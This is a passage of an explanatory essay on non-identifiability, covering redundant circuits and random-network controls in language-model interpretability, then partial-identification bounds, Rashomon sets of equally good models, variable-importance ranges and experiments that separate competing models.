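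In a separate, more convincing check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components. Their tests detected the difference, so they can find separate mechanisms. The tests could still have missed very small differences in the copying task, or specialisation within a single component.

### Groups of neurons

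Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied small groups of neurons in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and an intermediate step is identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the main character alone, which changed the answer to Simba. Across the three models, the same method changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

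A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was unsure, as measured by how far the correct answer's score was ahead of the intermediate one's:

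| Lead of the correct answer | Cases with separate subsets that each change the answer |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | 13 of 15 |
| 4 or more | 4 of 13 |

Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and many of the questions appear in more than one model, so the exact numbers are only suggestive. The same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up, as they roughly did in Yavuz's data. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. If the lead is 3, any four neurons change the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets that work. If the lead is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The separate subsets could therefore be parts of one pool of evidence rather than rival mechanisms.

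### One mechanism or many?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which several circuits perfectly reproduce a network's output, but only one explanation is complete. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both always gives the right output.

If A is set to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that includes only A. Only the explanation with both copies predicts every result. Choosing the smallest perfect circuit, a common way to break ties, would have discarded the correct explanation and left two equally simple wrong ones.

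The example suggests that two circuits describe different mechanisms only if they make different predictions about some further intervention. Counting the connections they share cannot show whether the mechanisms differ. Makou and colleagues have good evidence that, at least for copying, their circuits describe one redundant mechanism in different ways. Chen and colleagues show that a task leaves a wide choice of circuits, but not that their two circuits solve it by different algorithms.

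Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing whole classes of circuits instead of individual ones. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two models share an interpretation, without having to say what it is, they use the following steps:

1. Make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.
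2. Check whether each model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Activations are similar if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other.
3. Repeat this many times. If the models share an interpretation, their own variants should be more similar only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If their own variants are always more similar, the score is 0.

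Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They made 100 versions of each of six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average score between sorting and counting networks was 0.01. On the names task, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

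The method only partly avoids the original problem, because researchers need a circuit before they can decide which components to alter, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest they could have found a different one. The two families also differ in architecture and training data, which might make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm.

### Explanations of random networks

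In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the name to interpretability methods that find an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. It separates four problems:

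- **Estimation error:** the explanation changes with the random seed, the sample of prompts or the settings of the method.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatched claims:** the researchers measured something other than what they claim.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's lead for the correct answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The model relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, with no sign that it carried information about a particular city. The zeroing result alone therefore doesn't show that the neurons store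 facts about capitals.

The paper also distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues studied in predictive models, mainly affects methods that look for patterns in recorded activations, because many patterns can predict the same thing. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can reduce it. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient on their own, like the two copies of X. The remedy is to test more interventions. If some explanation predicts every result correctly, extra interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but cannot enlarge it. But in a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the pathways.

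Random networks provide a simple control for false discoveries. Researchers apply the same method to B networks with the same architecture but random weights, and count the number r that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

(1 + r)/(B + 1),

so with 100 random networks it can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports results of this test for probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation using only Pythia-160M's input embeddings,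 the vectors that represent words before any further processing. With random layers, this fell to about 38%, and by the final layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on the random ones.

The control measures what training has added, so a layer can fail the test and still contain information. For example, a word such as "terrible" reveals a lot about a review, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

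Causal methods can also find explanations in random networks. The paper cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that causal alignment can succeed on them in general. This can happen when the mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables is too flexible. If a random network keeps its inputs distinguishable, a sufficiently complex mapping can compute the algorithm's values from the activations, so the alignment succeeds even if the network doesn't compute those values. A high IIA is therefore much more informative when the mapping is simple.

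An explanation can pass a random control without being unique. Each of Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size, but the 75 differed from each other.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what the network will do and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, pointing out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, so engineers don't need to choose between them to build a bridge.

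The comparison works only for explanations that predict the same result for every experiment. The interpretations of the invented XOR network predict the same outputs for all four ordinary inputs, but different results when someone changes a neuron. A person who wants to control the network by changing that neuron needs to know which interpretation is right, even if they don't care about truth for its own sake.

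Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that arose from this difference in goals. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use, and so give a false picture of its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still supported prediction and control. Both can be right, because an intervention can reliably change behaviour without revealing how that behaviour normally arises.

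Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that each claim needs evidence of the matching kind. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three levels are association, intervention and counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
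|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism |
| A different activation would have made the model refuse one particular request | The change would have worked in this case | The change would work on other requests |

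Evidence that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour does not establish that it is necessary or unique. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The study was a pilot, and its result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely.

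Counterfactual evidence is sometimes easier to get for a network than for a patient, since researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But they still have to decide what else to hold fixed, and even if the output changes as predicted, that does not establish that the activation represents a concept such as honesty.

Joshi and colleagues respond to the pragmatic view by arguing that success on a test matters only if it carries over to the situations people care about. Suppose two explanations of refusal predict a model's behaviour equally well on every test prompt but disagree about a new kind of harmful request. A developer who relies on one of them is assuming that it is the right one, even if they don't care about mechanisms. The pragmatic view is safest when the tests closely resemble the intended use.

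This does not require a single correct explanation in every detail. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different uses need different degrees of identifiability. Steering a model towards politeness may only require finding the group of activation directions that together represent politeness, even if the individual directions are arbitrary. Editing one fact without disturbing others requires identifying the individual components. In the network with two copies of X, either copy is enough to predict the output, but forcing the output to 0 requires knowing about both.

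## What can be concluded when several parameterisations fit equally well?

When several parameterisations fit equally well, some conclusions still hold for all of them. On the farm that followed a fixed recipe, the coefficients of fertiliser and water must add up to 3. That sum is identified, so an analyst can estimate it and report an ordinary confidence interval. The same is true of ψ, which combines infectivity and clumping in the norovirus model.

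An identified combination of parameters can also limit the values of the individual parameters. Since b₁ + b₂ = 3, at least one of the coefficients is 1.5 or more. If the linear model is right, the farm can be sure that at least one of its inputs helps the crop, but not which one.

### Bounds

If a quantity is only set identified, an analyst can still report bounds on it. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, 800 of them answer, and 60% of those say yes. If m is the share of the other 200 who would say yes, the overall share is

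0.8·0.6 + 0.2·m = 0.48 + 0.2·m.

Since m lies between 0 and 1, the overall share lies between 48% and 68%. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the answers are missing. All values in the range fit the data equally well, so the midpoint, 58%, is not a best estimate.

These bounds do not show whether a majority would say yes. If 65% of respondents had said yes, the bounds would be 52% and 72%, and the pollster could conclude that a majority would say yes without assuming anything about the non-respondents. The pollster can also narrow the range by assuming that non-respondents are no more likely than respondents to say yes, which lowers the upper bound to 60%. Reaching half of the non-respondents would halve the range, whatever they answered.

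The bounds are themselves estimates, with standard errors of about 1.6 and 1.5 percentage points. A confidence region for the whole range of possible values must contain that range with a stated probability. Extending each bound outward by 1.96 standard errors gives a region from 44.9% to 70.9%. Each end has a 2.5% chance of not extending far enough, so the region contains the whole range at least 95% of the time. A region that need only contain the true share can be slightly narrower, because the true share cannot be at both ends of the range at once.

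An interval around a single estimate behaves very differently as the sample grows:

| | 1,000 people asked | 100,000 people asked |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval around the respondents' 60% | 56.6% to 63.4% | 59.7% to 60.3% |
| 95% region for the set | 44.9% to 70.9% | 47.7% to 68.3% |

The interval in the top row allows only for sampling error, so as the sample grows it would shrink towards 60% even if most of the missing people would have said no. The region for the set shrinks only towards the range from 48% to 68%.

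### Models that fit nearly as well

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to how often different models predict about equally well but give different accounts of the data. This is known as the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the idea into a definition. Given a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model f in the class for which

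average loss of f ≤ average loss of the reference model + ε.

The reference is often the best model in the class, but it could be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging injuries.

A Rashomon set is not an equivalence class, because it also contains models that are slightly worse, which more data could rule out. For example, when the farm's inputs have a correlation of 0.99, both coefficients are identifiable, so the equivalence class of (3, 0) contains nothing else. But if the noise variance is 1, the Rashomon set around it contains these values of b₁, even with unlimited data:

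| Tolerance, as a share of the lowest possible error | Values of b₁ in the set |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.29 to 3.71 |
| 5% | 1.41 to 4.59 |
| 20% | −0.17 to 6.17 |

With a million rows of data, a 95% confidence interval for b₁ would extend about 0.014 on either side of the estimate, so the 1% set would include many values that are clearly inconsistent with the data. With 100 rows, the interval would extend about 1.4 on either side, so the 1% set would leave out values that are consistent with the data. A tolerance of 3.84/n would make the set match the confidence interval in this example. Fisher and colleagues point out a similar connection between their method and profile likelihood.

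The set also depends on the model class. If the analyst allows only models in which neither input harms the crop, the last row of the table starts at 0. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) adds that the set depends on the loss function and the data.

McCormick also distinguishes prediction rules from mechanisms. The members of a Rashomon set are rules for predicting an outcome from the inputs. Different mechanisms can lead to the same rule, so even a Rashomon set with a single member would not identify the mechanism.

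### How important is an input?

Fisher and colleagues use the Rashomon set to find how much a good model can rely on an input, and how little. They define a model's reliance on an input as

(average loss after scrambling that input) / (average loss before).

Scrambling an input replaces each of its values with the value from another randomly chosen case, which destroys the information in the input but keeps its distribution the same. A reliance of 1 means scrambling does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means it doubles the loss.

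On the fixed-recipe farm, with squared error and with input and noise variances of 1, the reliance on an input with coefficient b is 1 + 2b². The equally good models differ enormously:

| Model | Reliance on fertiliser | Reliance on water |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 19 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 19 |
| (10, −7) | 201 | 99 |

If neither input can harm the crop, the reliance on each ranges from 1 to 19. Without that restriction, there is no upper limit. According to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), an input is important in every good model if the lower end of its range is high, and unimportant in every good model if the upper end is low. The farm's ranges are wide, so its data do not determine whether either input matters by itself.

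Reporting a separate range for each input can hide a trade-off between the inputs. Both of the farm's ranges include 1, the value for an input that the model ignores, but no good model can ignore both inputs. *Variable Importance Clouds* avoids this problem by recording each model's reliance on all the inputs together, as the rows of the table do.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they studied flexible models that predicted its scores well, and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. The conclusion assumes that at least one of these models relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does.

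*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) objects that a range of importance shows which values are possible but doesn't estimate the actual one. That is fair, but when the models really are equivalent, any single estimate requires an extra assumption. The paper also reports that importance measures computed from a Rashomon set can be unstable. This criticism seems more serious in practice, so an analyst should check whether the range changes much in new samples.

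### Finding the good models

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the Rashomon set of additive models with an ellipsoid. The curves in these models are step functions. Once the positions of the steps are fixed, the loss near its minimum is roughly a quadratic function of the step heights, so the models within the tolerance roughly fill an ellipsoid. The method then adjusts the ellipsoid to be as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the Rashomon set.

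In a diabetes data set, with a tolerance of 1%, blood glucose was the most important input in every good model. A curve from intensive-care data was much less certain. It dipped suddenly in one narrow range of a measurement called the PF ratio. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 (70%) had a downward jump there, and some of the others had an upward one. Only about 0.012% of the data fell in that range, so a large change in the curve there barely affected the loss. The 70% depends on the tolerance and on how the researchers sampled the models, so it is not the probability that the dip is real.

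Decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, have no such convenient geometry. Even with 20 yes-or-no inputs and at most four questions in a row, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* introduced a way to list all the good ones, judged by a loss that counts errors and adds a penalty for each leaf (end point). The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces them from best to worst, so a user can stop after any number.

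A faster approach is to estimate how good a partly built tree can become. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) complete each candidate with a quick heuristic and discard it if the completed tree's loss exceeds the allowed limit. On a data set about customers leaving a company, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, compared with nearly 35 hours for SORTeD. Every tree that PRAXIS returns meets the loss limit, but it can miss others that also do. When a complete list was available for comparison, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average.

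These methods require yes-or-no inputs, so analysts usually reduce a continuous input such as age to a few cut-offs. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by ruling out many cut-offs at once. Suppose the best tree that splits at one cut-off has a loss of 85 and the limit is 75. Moving the cut-off past 8 people can remove at most 8 errors, which leaves a loss of at least 77, so the algorithm can skip every cut-off in between. On a bicycle-rental data set, ArborEnum found the complete Rashomon set in 23 minutes, compared with 24 hours for SORTeD.

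The experiments also show how much the set of good trees depends on the model class. As ArborEnum added cut-offs, it found more good trees, more inputs that appeared in at least one of them, and more cases on which the trees disagreed. On some data sets, new inputs were still appearing late. An analyst who used only a few cut-offs might therefore wrongly report that no good tree uses a certain input.

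### Allowing for unrecorded variables

An importance range can also be misleading if an important variable is missing from the data. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) suppose that an unrecorded variable divides people into groups, each with its own rule linking the recorded inputs to the outcome. If the analyst can set an upper limit on the prediction error of every group's rule across the whole population, a Rashomon set with that limit contains all of those rules.

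A sample can make a rule look worse than it is, so the limit needs an allowance for sampling error. For an error rate, the allowance is

√(ln(C/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the sample size, C is at least the number of models in the population's Rashomon set, and δ is the accepted chance of missing one. With 10,000 people, a million models and δ = 0.1, it is about 2.8 percentage points. The method makes further allowances for the penalty on complex models, for error in measuring importance, and for differences between the groups.

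In tests on four partly simulated data sets, the resulting ranges contained the true importance at least as often as guaranteed. But Donnelly and colleagues gave the method the true values of the two quantities that depend on the unrecorded variable. An analyst working with real data would have to guess those values.

Donnelly and colleagues also analysed data on whether borrowers repay loans. The best model had an error rate of 29%, and every nearly optimal model relied on a risk score bought from outside agencies. But among models with error rates up to 32%, some did not need the score at all. They conclude that other, more interpretable information could easily replace the score. The analysis supports the weaker conclusion that an unrecorded variable could make the score unnecessary, but it does not show that such a variable exists.

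### Choosing data that separate the survivors

To choose between the remaining models, researchers can look for an experiment or measurement where the models' predictions differ by much more than the noise. On the fixed-recipe farm, raising both inputs together cannot distinguish the models, but raising only fertiliser can, since the (3, 0) model predicts a gain of 3 and the (0, 3) model predicts none.

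Suppose the farm chooses 50 of 100 plots at random, gives them one extra unit of fertiliser, gives the other 50 the usual amount, and keeps water the same on all of them. With a noise variance of 1, the difference between the two average yields has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. If the treated plots yield 3.1 more on average, the 95% interval for b₁ is about 2.7 to 3.5, which rules out (0, 3) and (10, −7). The old records give b₁ + b₂ = 3, so b₂ is about −0.1, even though the farm never varied water by itself.

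Raising fertiliser by one unit and cutting water by one would separate the models further. The predicted changes are 3 for (3, 0) and −3 for (0, 3), a gap of 6 instead of 3, so a quarter as many plots would give the same certainty. But this design relies more on the assumption that the two effects add together. Varying fertiliser alone measures its effect directly, at least at the usual level of water.

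Mendel's testcross works in the same way. If his theory is right, 20 testcross offspring would typically favour it over the coin-flip mechanism by about 300 to 1, whereas no number of second-generation offspring would distinguish the two.

The search for disagreement should cover the whole set of good models, because a few models trained in the same way may share a mistake. Fisher and colleagues note that their approach can bound good models' predictions for any particular case. An analyst can compute the highest and lowest predictions for each feasible experiment and choose the experiment with the widest gap relative to noise and cost. If no experiment is feasible, a new measurement may distinguish the models instead, as measuring clumping would for norovirus.

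### Reporting what remains

McCormick proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should provide at least one of the following:

- the assumptions that identify it, together with what remains unidentified
- a test on which the competing mechanisms make different predictions
- a description of the mechanisms that still fit, including what evidence would rule them out and how the conclusions depend on the assumptions.

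McCormick also suggests attaching a short "mechanism card" to each explanation. The farm's card could state that yield depends linearly on the two inputs, that no unrecorded cause varied with the recipe, and that the records are accurate. It would report that the coefficients sum to 3 and that their individual values are unknown. A card must also include at least one result that would disprove the proposed mechanism. If the farm claimed that only fertiliser matters, that result could be that adding fertiliser alone doesn't increase yield.

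One objection is that a set of models is harder to use than a single one. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to understand so many models, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that complete lists quickly become unmanageable.

Users can find a good model with a particular property without reading the whole list. Heile and colleagues point out that once a computer has listed the good trees, a simple loop can find the fairest one, or one that avoids a certain input. Zhong and colleagues' method took 0.04 seconds to find a good additive model whose blood-pressure curve never rises.

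Knowing only the ends of a range may also be enough to make a decision. Suppose neither input harms the crop, so an extra unit of fertiliser adds between 0 and 3 tonnes. If the unit costs as much as 4 tonnes of crop, buying it loses money under every model. If it costs as much as 1 tonne, the result could range from a loss of 1 tonne to a gain of 2, and a small trial may be worth paying for first.

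Choosing a model for convenience from those that fit equally well does not make it more likely to be true. A doctor may have good reasons to prefer a curve that never rises, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts' causal knowledge can help them choose between sets of inputs. But the choice depends on that knowledge as well as the data, so the doctor should report it as an assumption.
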